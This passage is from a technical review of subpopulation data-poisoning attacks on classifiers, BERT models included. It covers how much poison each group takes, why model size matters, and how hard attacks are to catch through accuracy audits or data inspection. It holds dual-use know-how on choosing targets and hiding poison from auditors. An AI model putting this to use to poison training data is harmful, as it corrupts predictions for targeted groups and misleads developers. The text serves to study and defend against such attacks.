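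Random label flipping with the same number of points left accuracies of 31.4%, 2.8% and 15.5%, so it was nearly as effective on these data. One reason may be that 53 of the 57 features can only be 0 or 1, which leaves the attacker little room to optimize the poison.

### Fifteen thousand groups

Rose and colleagues applied this method to far more groups. They generated 1,430 synthetic datasets, each with two clouds of points in a plane, one per class. The datasets covered 13 distances between the clouds and 11 levels of label noise, the share of points with random labels, with ten random versions of each combination. A clustering algorithm divided each dataset into 16 clusters, and the negative-class points in each cluster formed a group. This gave 21,908 nonempty groups. The clean model already misclassified at least half of the points in 9,591 of them, which left 12,317 groups to attack.

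They also formed 4,338 groups of low earners in the census data by matching them on up to three attributes, such as education and type of work. Of these groups, 2,736 needed at least one poison point.

Rose and colleagues made target models for each group that misclassified between 50% and 100% of it, and ran an attack with each model as the target. They then used the resulting models as new targets, tried the KKT attack as well, and kept the smallest successful set of poison. The KKT attack never gave the best result, while the second round of targets did for 3,736 of the synthetic groups but only three of the census groups. In most cases, the amount of poison was close to the theoretical minimum for at least one of the target models. They conclude that any large improvement would probably have to come from better target models.

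Some of the variation in difficulty comes from the dataset as a whole. When the classes overlap or many labels are random, almost every group is easy to attack. A model trained on overlapping classes fits its data only slightly better than many other models would, so a little poison can change it. In one poorly separated dataset of 2,000 points, the hardest group took only 70 poison points, a difficulty of 0.035. In a well-separated dataset, difficulty ranged from just over 0.05 to just under 0.36.

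To explain the differences between groups, Rose and colleagues tested four properties:

- the loss gap between the clean model and the cheapest target model, meaning the one with the lowest clean loss among those that misclassify at least half of the group
- the clean model's accuracy on the group
- the clean model's loss on the group
- the group's share of the training data

In both the synthetic and the census data, only the loss gap correlated strongly with attack difficulty. The other three factors didn't predict difficulty individually. They might in combination, but the study didn't test that.

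The correlation with the loss gap isn't very surprising, because the theorems already connect the gap to the amount of poison needed to reach a target model, and Rose and colleagues computed the gap from the same target models that their attack used. The correlation wasn't guaranteed, though, since the theorems are about reproducing a model and attack difficulty is about misclassifying half of a group. The failure of the simpler properties is arguably more useful to know, because it means that nobody can estimate a group's vulnerability from its size or the model's accuracy on it. Using the loss gap instead requires training models that misclassify the group.

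### Moving the boundary

The synthetic data show why the loss gap matters, because a linear classifier in a plane is a straight line. The poison has to move the line until the target group is on the wrong side. Every clean point outside the group that also ends up on the wrong side adds to the training loss and pulls the line back. Rose and colleagues call this "resistance". A group is easy to poison if the line can move across it with little resistance from other data.

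A group at the outer edge of a cloud often takes few poison points, since the line can tilt to put it on the other side while leaving nearly all other points on the same side as before. A straight line can't do this to a group in the middle of a cloud without also switching the side of many surrounding points, as with the second circle in the 2019 example. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article by the same researchers, includes a central group that took more than 800 poison points. Even in a dataset with purely random labels, where every attack was easy, central groups tended to take more poison points than those at the edge.

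The choice of target model can matter as much as the choice of group. In one example, Rose and colleagues attacked the same group with two target models, both of which misclassified all of it. To make the victim's model misclassify half of the group, the attack needed 87 poison points with the target that had the lower clean loss and 647 with the other. The algorithm is given only the target model, not the attacker's reason for choosing it. If the target also changes predictions for points outside the group, the algorithm uses poison to reproduce those changes too, while the clean data counteracts them. The measured difficulty of a group therefore depends partly on how well the attacker searched for targets, which is why Rose and colleagues tried so many.

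### Two almost identical groups

The census data has 57 features, so it can't be plotted in a plane, and a group's description is a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, two groups of women with clerical jobs and low incomes differ only in relationship status, which is "not in family" for one and "unmarried" for the other. The clean model classified both perfectly, and they made up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training set, yet their difficulties were 0.07 and 0.02. That is roughly 1,100 poison points for the group of about 200 women and 310 for the group of about 170.

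Rose and colleagues looked for a property with an everyday meaning that could explain these differences. The best candidate was what they call ambient positivity. Each group contains only low earners, but its description usually fits some high earners too. Ambient positivity is the share of high earners among everyone who fits the description. High earners help the attacker because their correct labels already push the model towards predicting a high income for people who fit that description.

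Higher ambient positivity was associated with lower difficulty in a selection of groups that the clean model classified perfectly and that each made up 1% to 2% of the training set. But when Rose and colleagues compared similar groups with ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3, difficulty still varied widely. The high earners who fit the description are only some of the people whose data affect the boundary near the group. The loss gap is measured over the whole training set, including people who don't fit the description but have similar records.

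### Are low-confidence groups the easiest?

Jagielski and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation, though they didn't test it. They wrote that a group close to the decision boundary, where the model has low confidence, may be easier to attack than one the model classifies with high confidence.

Groups near the decision boundary are plausibly easier to poison, since the boundary has less far to move. This agrees with the comparison between datasets, where groups are easier to attack when the clean model separates the classes badly. But distance from the boundary doesn't work well for comparing individual groups. Clean loss and clean accuracy both reflect that distance, and neither predicted difficulty by itself. In one well-separated dataset, two groups of similar size were about equally far from the boundary and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet one took only half as many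 poison points as the other. A group can also lie near the boundary but be surrounded by points that the model classifies confidently, so moving the boundary across the group means misclassifying its neighbours too.

However, the study may understate the importance of confidence because it excluded every group that the clean model already mostly got wrong, which was 44% of the synthetic groups and 37% of the census groups. Those groups need no poison. Confidence therefore separates groups that need no attack from those that do, but it is a weak predictor of how much poison the remaining groups will take.

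### Does the size of the group matter?

Rose and colleagues found no clear correlation between a group's size and how hard it is to attack. Gupta and colleagues, who attacked neural networks by relabelling group members, found that larger groups generally suffered more damage. When the task was detecting toxic internet comments, target damage at α = 2 averaged 48 percentage points for a group with 314 training comments and 79 points for a group with 5,541. For the smallest groups, damage averaged only about 4 points for comments and 9 for face photographs, even at high poisoning rates. Gupta and colleagues suggest that attacks on annotated groups don't work below a threshold size.

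These results seem to conflict because they measure different things. Rose and colleagues set the damage at half of the group and count the total poison needed, while Gupta and colleagues set the amount of poison per group member and measure the damage. At α = 2, they changed about 209 labels (0.08% of the training set) in the group of 314 comments and about 3,694 (1.4%) in the group of 5,541, so the larger group received almost 18 times as much poison.

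If the total amount of poison needed doesn't depend on group size, small groups should appear resistant whenever the attacker adds poison in proportion to size. The table illustrates this with three invented groups that each need 300 poison points to reach 50% error.

| Group members in the training set | Poison needed for 50% error | α needed | Does an attack at α = 1 succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
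| 100 | 300 | 3 | No |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | Just |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | Yes |

All three groups have the same attack difficulty, but at α = 1 the attack fails on the smallest and easily succeeds on the largest. The first finding would therefore lead us to expect the second. They may still have different causes, because the two studies used different models, data and ways of making poison.

In the census data, the attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poison points, while the attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281. Measured by total poison, the never-married group was more than five times as hard to attack. But it is probably larger by an even greater factor, in which case it took less poison per person.

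Which measure is more useful depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker who can insert 500 examples into a web crawl has a fixed total, and a group's size doesn't tell them much about whether 500 will be enough. An attacker who labels data for one group may be able to corrupt a certain share of it, and can expect to do more damage to a large group.

Size may also matter less for clusters than for annotated groups. Jagielski and colleagues also set poison in proportion to group size, but found little difference between dividing their data into 50 clusters and dividing them into 400, which for CIFAR-10 average about 500 and 60 images each. This is possibly because a cluster consists of inputs that the network already represents similarly, so even a small one may have few outside points among its members to counteract the poison. People who share a few annotations can be scattered among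 many others, and the smaller the group, the more the others' correct labels are likely to outweigh the poison.

### Beyond linear models

The convergence theorem requires a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, and Rose and colleagues tested only linear SVMs. They argue that their conclusions might still apply to deep networks. The last layer of a network is often a linear classifier on the network's internal representation. If groups keep their positions relative to other data in that representation, the same geometric reasoning could apply there. But this holds only if the earlier layers stay fixed. If the victim retrains the whole network, poison can change the representation as well as the boundary, and could in principle move a group away from the data that protected it.

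Suya and colleagues tried their attack on a small three-layer network, with all handwritten 1s as the group. At first, accuracy on the 1s fell by less than two percentage points, even with poison equal to about half of the clean data. The attack began to work when they restricted the poison to real images with false labels, and it then did more damage than random label flipping. But the results varied greatly with the network's random initial parameters, some of which made errors on the group more likely. For such a network, a group doesn't have a single attack difficulty, because the amount of poison needed depends partly on chance. On convolutional networks, the attack was too erratic to be useful.

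*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests related ideas on deep networks, but for attacks on single images instead of groups. Its simplest predictor is how consistently clean models classify an image correctly during training. For CIFAR-10, this was measured by training 100 clean models for 40 rounds each and counting how often they got the image right. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the aeroplanes that clean models classified most consistently, and 94% against those they classified least consistently. These aeroplanes were the extremes, and for 200 randomly chosen images from one class, the correlation between consistency and attack success was only −0.14 with gradient matching and −0.51 with another attack.

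As with groups in linear models, an input could be easy to poison even when the finished model was highly confident about it. In one comparison, the study selected images that clean models had classified less consistently but ended up highly confident about. Average confidence was 99.99% for these images and 99.85% for the most consistently classified ones, yet attacks succeeded against 91% of the first set and 47% of the second.

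The study also uses two measures that depend on which wrong answer the attacker wants. The first, poisoning distance, is the length of the shortest single gradient step that makes a clean model give that answer. The second is the minimum poison budget for the model that results from this step, computed with the threshold that Lu and colleagues derived for attacks on overall accuracy. This budget is more similar to the loss gap than poisoning distance is, because it depends on how strongly the clean data pull training away from a model that makes the desired mistake.

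For each of the ten true classes, the study compared the hardest wrong answer to produce with the easiest. The minimum budget was higher on average for the hardest answer in eight classes, and so was the poisoning distance. But the differences were mostly small compared with the variation between images, so neither measure is reliable for a single image.

Consistency during training also failed to predict which images were easy to attack on a second dataset, TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. For one choice of wrong answer, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time against the most consistently classified images and 25% against the least consistent ones, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. The study attributes this mainly to underfitting. With so few images per class, the models' answers fluctuated throughout training, so consistency was a poor measure of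 how firmly the clean data supported the right answer.

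## Are larger models easier to poison group by group?

A linear classifier usually can't misclassify a group in the middle of its class without misclassifying many of the group's neighbours. A larger model can bend its decision boundary around the group, so it might learn the attacker's labels there and the correct labels everywhere else. Gupta and colleagues tested this on census records, internet comments and photographs of faces. Larger models usually lost more accuracy on the attacked groups, but the difference varied a lot between groups and almost disappeared for the largest groups. They explain this using a theory of why models memorize rare examples.

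### Data as a mixture of groups

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes each class as a mixture of many groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ by species, viewpoint and background. A few groups are common and many are rare, so many groups will have only one example in the training set.

If such a group makes up about 1/n of all data, learning its one label is worthwhile, because that improves predictions for every future member. If the group is far rarer, the label is nearly useless, since another member will probably never turn up. A learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so its best policy is to learn the label either way. Feldman calculates how much error is added by not doing so, for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the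 only ones from their group. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that guesses on these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

Feldman measures the memorization of a training example (x, y) as

mem = P(a model trained with the example predicts y for x) − P(a model trained without it predicts y for x).

An example's memorization score is high if the model gets its label right only because it was trained on that example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated these scores on standard benchmarks and found that memorization improved accuracy on unseen examples.

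A learner that memorizes single labels will also memorize wrong ones. This does little harm if wrong labels are rare, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists that rarity among the theory's assumptions. A poisoning attacker deliberately violates that assumption for one group.

### Why some learners can't resist the attack

Jagielski and colleagues use a simplified version of Feldman's mixture to prove that learners with a strict form of local dependence have no defence against subpopulation attacks. Such a learner's prediction for an input depends only on the training labels from that input's own group. The simplest example predicts the group's most common training label for every member. Nearest-neighbour classifiers work in much the same way. Feldman shows that linear classifiers can too, if the data have many dimensions and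 the groups are different enough from each other, and expects the same of neural networks.

With two classes, 0 and 1, the proof goes like this:

1. The clean training set has n examples from k groups, so the smallest group has at most n/k examples. Call their number g, and suppose that all of them have the label 1.
2. The attacker adds g more examples from this group with the label 0.
3. The group now has g examples with each label. The training set would contain the same labels if 0 were the truth and the attacker had added the 1s.
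4. A learner that uses only these labels has to treat both situations identically. If it predicts 1 with probability q, it is right with probability q in one situation and 1 − q in the other, so it can't do better than a coin toss in both.

A defence that has no information beyond the training labels can't get around this. Jagielski and colleagues point out that one with a carefully annotated validation set might.

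Equal numbers of poison and clean points only produce a tie. Under the theorem, the learner keeps its original answer with probability below 1/2, but a learner that breaks ties at random keeps it with probability exactly 1/2. One more poison point changes the answer of any learner that follows the majority. If the group's clean labels disagree, the attacker needs fewer points. In a group with eight 1s and four 0s, adding five 0s makes 0 the majority label.

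The smallest group is often much smaller than n/k. Let w be its share of the data distribution. (The original proof calls this α, which elsewhere stands for the poisoning rate.) The group has wn training examples on average, and by the theorem's second part, fewer than 2wn poison points suffice with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). In Jagielski and colleagues' example, n = 1,000, k = 5 and w = 0.01. The n/k argument gives a bound of 200 poison points, but the group has only ten members on average, so the new bound is 20, with a stated probability of 99.3%.

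That probability comes from a nonstandard version of the Chernoff bound, which limits how often a random count far exceeds its average μ. Jagielski and colleagues write the chance of exceeding (1 + t)μ as at most exp(−t²μ/(2t)). The standard bound, which Gupta and colleagues use in their proof, is exp(−t²μ/(2 + t)). With t = 1, the standard bound gives a guarantee of 1 − exp(−wn/3), or about 96.4% in the example, so the conclusion still holds. A direct calculation gives the attacker better odds than either bound, since 20 poison points outnumber the group's clean members about 99.7% of the time.

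### From the smallest group to any group

Gupta and colleagues extend the theorem to every group, for an attacker who relabels existing examples. They also loosen the definition of local dependence. Under their definition, a learner is δ-local if its predictions for a training example and for a random member of the same group differ by at most δ in total variation distance. With two classes, this distance is the difference in the probability of predicting 1.

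The theorem covers only δ = 0, where the learner treats every example in a group alike. If the learner also minimizes training mistakes, it must choose the most common label in each group, so an attacker who flips more than half of a group's labels controls the prediction for the whole group. The theorem sets the attack size at 2wn flipped labels, which is twice the average number in the group, and an attacker can't flip more labels than the group has. But the proof only requires flipping just over half of them, so six flips are enough for a group of ten examples.

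Gupta and colleagues write that δ = 0 gives the same definition as the 2021 theorem, but it covers only half of that definition. A model that labels every comment "not toxic" meets the δ = 0 condition because it treats all members of each group alike, yet flipping one group's labels may have no effect on it. The proof also requires a learner that can choose a label for one group without changing its answers for others. Neither theorem mentions the number of parameters, but size could matter here because a small model may be unable to choose one group's label separately.

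Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with artificial two-dimensional data, with 25 clusters around two class centres. They poisoned one cluster at α = 2. The boundary of a logistic regression model barely moved, because nearby clusters with correct labels held it in place. The boundary of a neural network with two layers and 300 nodes bent around the poisoned cluster.

### What happened in 1,626 poisoning runs

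Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on real data, using groups defined by annotations. The last two columns of the table show how much greater the target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest, averaged over groups.

| Dataset and task | Training examples | Models | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high or low income | 32,561 | Logistic regression and small neural networks of various widths and depths | 82% more | 89% more |
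| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | 269,037 | BERT Tiny, BERT Small, BERT Medium, DistilBERT | 27% more | 45% more |
| CelebA: male or female face | 162,770 | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101 (11, 26 and 45 million parameters) | No difference | 22% more |

These are relative figures. If the smallest model lost 40 percentage points, "45% more" would mean a loss of 58.

Larger models may lose more accuracy partly because they often start with higher clean accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also tended to end up less accurate than smaller models. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 comment groups, and the larger face models did worse on six of eight groups. The comment result is suggestive but not overwhelming, since a split of 21 or more out of 32 would happen about 5% of the time if size made no difference and the groups were independent.

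Most of the difference between models comes from medium-sized groups. The attack did little to the smallest groups in any model, and the largest groups lost about the same accuracy in every model, with a gap of only two percentage points for comments and one for faces at α = 2. For one medium-sized group, 314 non-toxic comments annotated as being about Buddhists, target damage was 2% in BERT Tiny and 82% in BERT Medium.

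Even in this group, damage didn't always rise with model size. It averaged 48% over the four models, so BERT Small and DistilBERT must have averaged about 54%. The biggest gap between any two models was 80 points, so DistilBERT, the largest, was damaged no more than BERT Medium. The models also don't always differ this much on medium-sized groups. For 3,111 toxic comments annotated as being about Black people, they differed by at most 22 points. CelebA had only a few medium-sized groups, and the ordering by model size was less clear there.

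The attacked feature also matters. Among groups that made up about 3% of the training data, damage to the largest model reached 80% on Adult but only about 35% on CivilComments and 25% on CelebA. These figures are rough, since one slightly smaller comment group averaged 79%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a group is easier to attack if the model can readily recognize its members. Gender and education are columns in the Adult census data, and a few words can reveal a comment's topic, but a face model has to infer hair colour and age from pixels. The Adult models were small even relative to their dataset, yet they had the highest damage and the strongest relationship between damage and size. A model therefore doesn't need a high parameter count for a group attack to work.

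### Small against large in 2021

Jagielski and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern. On every dataset where they attacked both a small and a large model, the five worst-hit groups lost more accuracy on average in the large model at every poisoning rate. They suggest that larger models may learn boundaries more specific to each subpopulation.

These comparisons don't isolate size, though. On CIFAR-10, the two models also differed in architecture, and only the large one was pretrained. On faces and film reviews, they differed only in how much of the same network the victim retrained. A network whose early layers stay fixed can't change how it represents the attacked group, and this limit may matter more than the network's total size. The attacks also used clusters from each model's own representation, so the small and large models weren't necessarily attacked on the same groups.

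Average collateral damage at α = 1 was higher in the large model than in the small one for faces (2.9 percentage points against 0.3) and film reviews (0.5 against −0.3), and about the same for CIFAR-10. This doesn't fit the idea that large models treat each group separately, because an attack on one group should then not affect the others.

### Real networks don't take a majority vote

In the 2021 study, neural networks lost accuracy on a group long before the poison had a majority there, and no group fell to 0% accuracy even at α = 2. By contrast, a learner that takes a majority vote in each group would be unaffected until the wrong labels outnumbered the right ones, and would then fail on the whole group.

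*Distributional Generalization* (2020) suggests another possible rule. In its experiments, when a share of one class had a particular wrong label in training, classifiers that fit every training label made that mistake on about the same share of the class's test images. The table compares the two rules' predictions with results from the large CIFAR-10 model of Jagielski and colleagues. The predictions assume that the clean model makes no mistakes on the group.

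| α | Wrong labels in the group | Damage under a majority vote | Damage if errors match the share of wrong labels | Actual damage, average of worst five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0 | 33 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 50% | A tie | 50 | 61.6 |
| 2 | 67% | 100 | 67 | 62.7 |

The second rule fits much better, though the closeness may be partly luck because the averages cover only the worst-hit groups. It doesn't fit BERT Medium's 82% at α = 2, which lies between the 67% predicted by the matching rule and the 100% predicted by a majority vote. A little poison damages these networks more than it damages the learner in the theorems, but they are harder to ruin completely.

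### Memorization may be the wrong explanation

Gupta and colleagues argue that larger models memorize more, which makes them more locally dependent and therefore easier to attack. There is some evidence for the first step. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) estimated Feldman's score for networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the average score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly. The larger networks already fit every training example, and they got better at predicting examples they hadn't seen, so they depended less on any single one. But the scores of ambiguous and mislabelled examples often kept rising as the networks grew. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the average score also kept rising.

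*Captured by Captions* (2025) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On the study's own measure, memorization averaged 0.457 in a large version and 0.438 in a smaller one. Examples with wrong captions scored 0.586.

This doesn't show that larger models are easier to poison group by group, because memorizing a poison point is different from extending its label to the rest of the group. Suppose a two-class model fits all its poison labels, so that the first term of the memorization score is 1. The second term is the chance that a model trained without a given poison point would still assign it the attacker's label. Without that point in the training data, it is just another unseen member of the group, so on average this chance is about equal to the group's error rate after the attack. Therefore

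average memorization of the poison ≈ 1 − error rate in the group.

The poison's average memorization score is about 0.18 if the model misclassifies 82% of the group, but close to 1 if the model fits every poison point and still gets the rest of the group right. A high score is thus a sign that the attack has failed to generalize.

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) shows that memorized labels can have little effect on predictions for other inputs. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they made confident predictions that differed from one network to the next. They would have agreed if each had given a new image the label of the most similar training image, by some common measure. Larger training sets also required wider networks to fit the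 random labels. The poison in a group attack, however, is easier to learn as a pattern than random labels are, because similar inputs all get the same wrong label.

A large network therefore has enough capacity to fit the poison in two ways. It can learn one exception for the whole group, which is what the attacker wants, or many exceptions for individual points, which helps the attacker little. The experiments suggest that larger models often learn the group exception, but the theory doesn't explain why.

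Feldman's argument applies more directly to groups with only one or two training examples, where a single wrong label might decide the prediction for every member. Yet Gupta and colleagues could hardly damage the smallest annotated groups. This may be because a category such as "toxic comments about atheists" isn't a single group in Feldman's sense. Feldman notes that the relevant groups depend on the learning algorithm's representation and needn't match categories people would recognize. An annotated group of 126 comments may contain dozens of such groups.

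### Larger classifiers can be robust to scattered errors

Other research seems to point the opposite way. In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) fine-tuned pretrained image models on data with random wrong labels. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the larger of two vision transformers fell from 94.6% to 91.8% accuracy, and the smaller from 88.3% to 84.2%. On CIFAR-100, the larger model was still more accurate, but its accuracy fell slightly more, by 6.4 percentage points compared with 5.7 for the smaller model.

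The amount of data can matter more than model size. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), a vision transformer trained from scratch on all 1.28 million ImageNet images was almost unaffected when half the training labels were wrong. On subsets with 10 or 100 classes, accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose.

These findings are consistent with the results on group attacks. When Mots'oehli and colleagues made half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, they spread the errors evenly over the classes, so each wrong label made up at most about 6% of the total. In a typical group, the right label was still far more common than any other, and a majority vote would have recovered it. A subpopulation attacker instead puts the same wrong label on many members of one group. A model that relies on local patterns can therefore resist many scattered errors and still fail when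 far fewer are concentrated in one group. Extra data from other groups may not help against such an attack, and extra data from the attacked group doesn't help if the poison grows in proportion.

The two studies of group attacks tested models with at most 134 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. For language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, *PoisonForge* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability to a related attack on whole task categories. The trend Gupta and colleagues found within families of small models may not continue in much larger ones.

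A developer who shrinks a model to protect a minority group from poisoning could make it less accurate for that group even if nobody attacks. Feldman's theory predicts that limiting a model's ability to memorize, for example by compressing it, lowers accuracy most on rare groups. Earlier experiments that Gupta and colleagues cite fit this prediction. Removing parameters from trained networks barely changed overall accuracy but disproportionately hurt performance on unusual examples.

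## How visible is the attack, and what does staying hidden cost?

A developer could notice a subpopulation attack in the model's overall accuracy, in its accuracy on particular groups, or in the training data. The same attack can be obvious in one of these and very hard to see in another. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked clusters of CIFAR-10 images at α = 1, half of the training labels in each cluster were false and accuracy on the worst-hit clusters fell by more than 60 percentage points, but overall accuracy probably fell by less than two points.

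### Overall accuracy

As before, the fall in overall accuracy is the average of the target damage T and the collateral damage C, weighted by the attacked group's share w of all inputs:

fall in overall accuracy = w·T + (1 − w)·C.

If C is zero, the fall equals the share of all inputs on which the attack causes errors, so the attacker can reduce it only by causing fewer errors. Collateral damage makes the attack more visible without helping the attacker.

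Jagielski and colleagues measured average collateral damage at α = 1 for the five worst-hit clusters in each experiment. The table combines these figures with the clusters' target damage and sizes. The last three columns are calculated from the formula. All values except w are in percentage points.

| Data and model | w | T | C | Fall from inside the group | Fall from outside it | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
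| CIFAR-10, large | 0.72% | 61.6 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.48% | 32.7 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| UTKFace, large | 0.54% | 38.5 | 2.9 | 0.21 | 2.88 | 3.09 |
| UTKFace, small | 0.68% | 13.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| IMDB, large | 1.09% | 12.9 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, small | 1.37% | 2.9 | −0.29 | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.25 |

In the large CIFAR-10 model, about three quarters of the fall in overall accuracy comes from images outside the attacked group. If the group were half as large and C stayed the same, overall accuracy would still fall by about 1.5 points. If the group kept its size but accuracy outside it did not change, the fall would be only 0.45 points. Choosing a group that is well separated from other data therefore does more to hide an attack from someone who watches overall accuracy than choosing a small group.

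Some of the measured collateral damage is probably noise. After poisoning, the small film-review model became slightly more accurate outside the attacked groups, which suggests that accuracy varies by a few tenths of a point between training runs. Film reviews were also the best case for the attacker at higher poisoning rates. Even at α = 2, collateral damage never exceeded 0.16 points in the small review model or 0.99 in the large one.

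A fall of 1.7 points is well outside the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, which is about 0.3 points at this accuracy. But the developer never trains the clean model, so has no exact baseline. If the new model replaces an older one, the developer may well blame the difference on new data or changed settings. A developer who retrains the same model on slowly growing data is more likely to notice the drop.

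### How many test examples an audit needs

Suppose an auditor knows that the model's accuracy on a group should be a₀ and wants to notice if it has dropped to a₁. The auditor tests n labelled members of the group. To raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and catch a real drop 80% of the time, the auditor needs roughly

n = [1.645·√(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.842·√(a₁(1 − a₁))]² / (a₀ − a₁)².

The two square roots measure how much a test result varies by chance, before and after the drop. The table applies the formula to a group whose normal accuracy is 90%. The first two rows use an exact calculation instead, because the formula is unreliable for very small samples.

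| Fall in the group's accuracy | Group members needed | Random test inputs needed if the group is 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 6 | 600 |
| 20 points | 25 | 2,500 |
| 10 points | 70 | 7,000 |
| 5 points | 250 | 25,000 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | 147,000 |

Anyone who checks the right group can easily see a severe attack, but moderate damage to a small group is much harder to see. The CIFAR-10 clusters in the first table have about 70 test images each, far more than an auditor needs to notice a 60-point drop in accuracy.

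The last column grows in proportion to 1/w, because a random test set contains few members of a rare group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives an example of a system that is allowed to fail on at most 5% of tasks. The system fails on 15% of tasks from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and on 2% of the rest. It passes an audit of 400 random tasks, about four of them from the group, 85% of the time. It almost always passes an audit of 1,600 tasks, because its overall failure rate is below the limit. Showing that an acceptable group meets the limit takes 312 tasks from that group, or 31,200 random tasks. An auditor who knows which group to check can avoid most of this testing by collecting tasks from the group directly.

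Medical audits run into these limits. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024), a plan for a cancer registry, calculates that 1,506 pathology reports are needed to establish that a model performs within two points of human experts, if accuracy is about 98%. Doing the same for a group that makes up 1% of reports would take around 150,000 randomly chosen reports. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical models, 75% of the groups defined by one attribute had enough patients for a reliable test, compared with 31.3% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three.

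Some kinds of error take still more data to detect. An audit of missed diagnoses can use only patients who have the disease, so if one group member in ten is ill, the auditor needs ten times as many members. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), who tested audit methods on synthetic patients in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can produce the same clean result whether no disparity exists, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small.

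### Groups that nobody has named

Most audits compare predefined categories, such as sex or age, and an attack on a cluster may barely change the accuracy of any of them. For example, the UTKFace clusters in the large model were 0.54% of the data and lost 38.5 points of accuracy. If such a cluster lies entirely within a demographic category that makes up a quarter of the data, it is about 2.2% of that category. The category's accuracy then falls by only 0.8 points, ignoring collateral damage. Detecting a fall that small would take over 3,000 test faces from the category, but a quarter of the UTKFace test set is about 1,500. If the cluster is spread over several categories, the fall in each is smaller still.

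Collateral damage doesn't help this auditor much either. It averaged 2.9 points in the same model, but if it is spread over all categories, the model looks slightly worse overall rather than attacked on a particular group.

The auditor could instead search for groups on which the model does badly, without choosing them in advance. Testing 100 clusters with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms on a clean model. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor has to set a much stricter threshold for each cluster. A cluster then needs about 175 members, rather than about 70, for the auditor to notice a 10-point fall. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, adds statistical tests because scores for small groups fluctuate a lot by chance.

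Even when a search finds a weak cluster, it doesn't show that an attack caused the weakness. Models often do worse on rare or difficult groups without any attack, so the developer may simply conclude that the cluster needs more data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest an annotated validation set as a remedy, but this requires the developer to know which groups an attacker might choose.

### The training data

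At α = 2, two thirds of the attacked group's training labels are false. Anyone who checks ten random examples from the group will almost certainly find at least two false labels; the chance of finding fewer is about 1 in 2,800. But the poison points are rare in the dataset as a whole. For an average cluster in the large CIFAR-10 experiment, α = 2 means about 362 poison points, or 1.4% of the training set. Someone who checks 200 random images from the full set would find about three on average, which could easily pass for ordinary labelling mistakes.

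A middle option is to inspect the data one class at a time. Jagielski and colleagues give all the poison for a group the same false label, so it all ends up in one class. A class in their CIFAR-10 training set has about 2,500 images. If all 362 poison points are dogs labelled "ship", roughly one "ship" in eight is a dog, and a person scrolling through the class would quickly notice. The attack is better hidden when there are few classes and the group is small. In the face experiment, poisoning a typical cluster at α = 2 adds about 76 faces to a class of roughly 3,500, or 2%. The attacker could also choose a more plausible label, such as "cat" for dogs, though this might do less damage.

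The inputs themselves can also give an attack away. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied an existing attack on LASSO, a linear method that also selects which features to use. The attack moves each poison point in whatever direction does the most damage, until it reaches the edge of the allowed range. If that range extends far beyond the real data, the poison is powerful, but a simple search for outliers finds it. If the range lies well inside the real data, the poison blends in and does little. Frederickson and colleagues let the attacker choose a compromise by maximizing

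W′ = W − φ·Λ,

where W is the damage, Λ measures how much a poison point stands out, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about standing out. In one version, Λ is infinite if the point is too far from its nearest neighbour in the data, and zero otherwise.

Basic label flipping uses real inputs, so an outlier search that ignores labels can't detect it. Using real inputs may limit the damage, however, since optimized images did far more harm than unaltered ones on the small face model. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which avoiding detection weakens each poison point, so the attacker needs more of them but can still succeed. When the attack targets a group, the extra points raise the share of false labels in that group, which makes the attack easier to see for anyone who inspects it.

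*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) formally defines poisoning and proves that any attack that is effective under that definition is also detectable. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the theorem that some learners can't resist subpopulation attacks, because a person can see that a group has equal numbers of two contradictory labels without being able to tell which are true.

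### Chest X-rays

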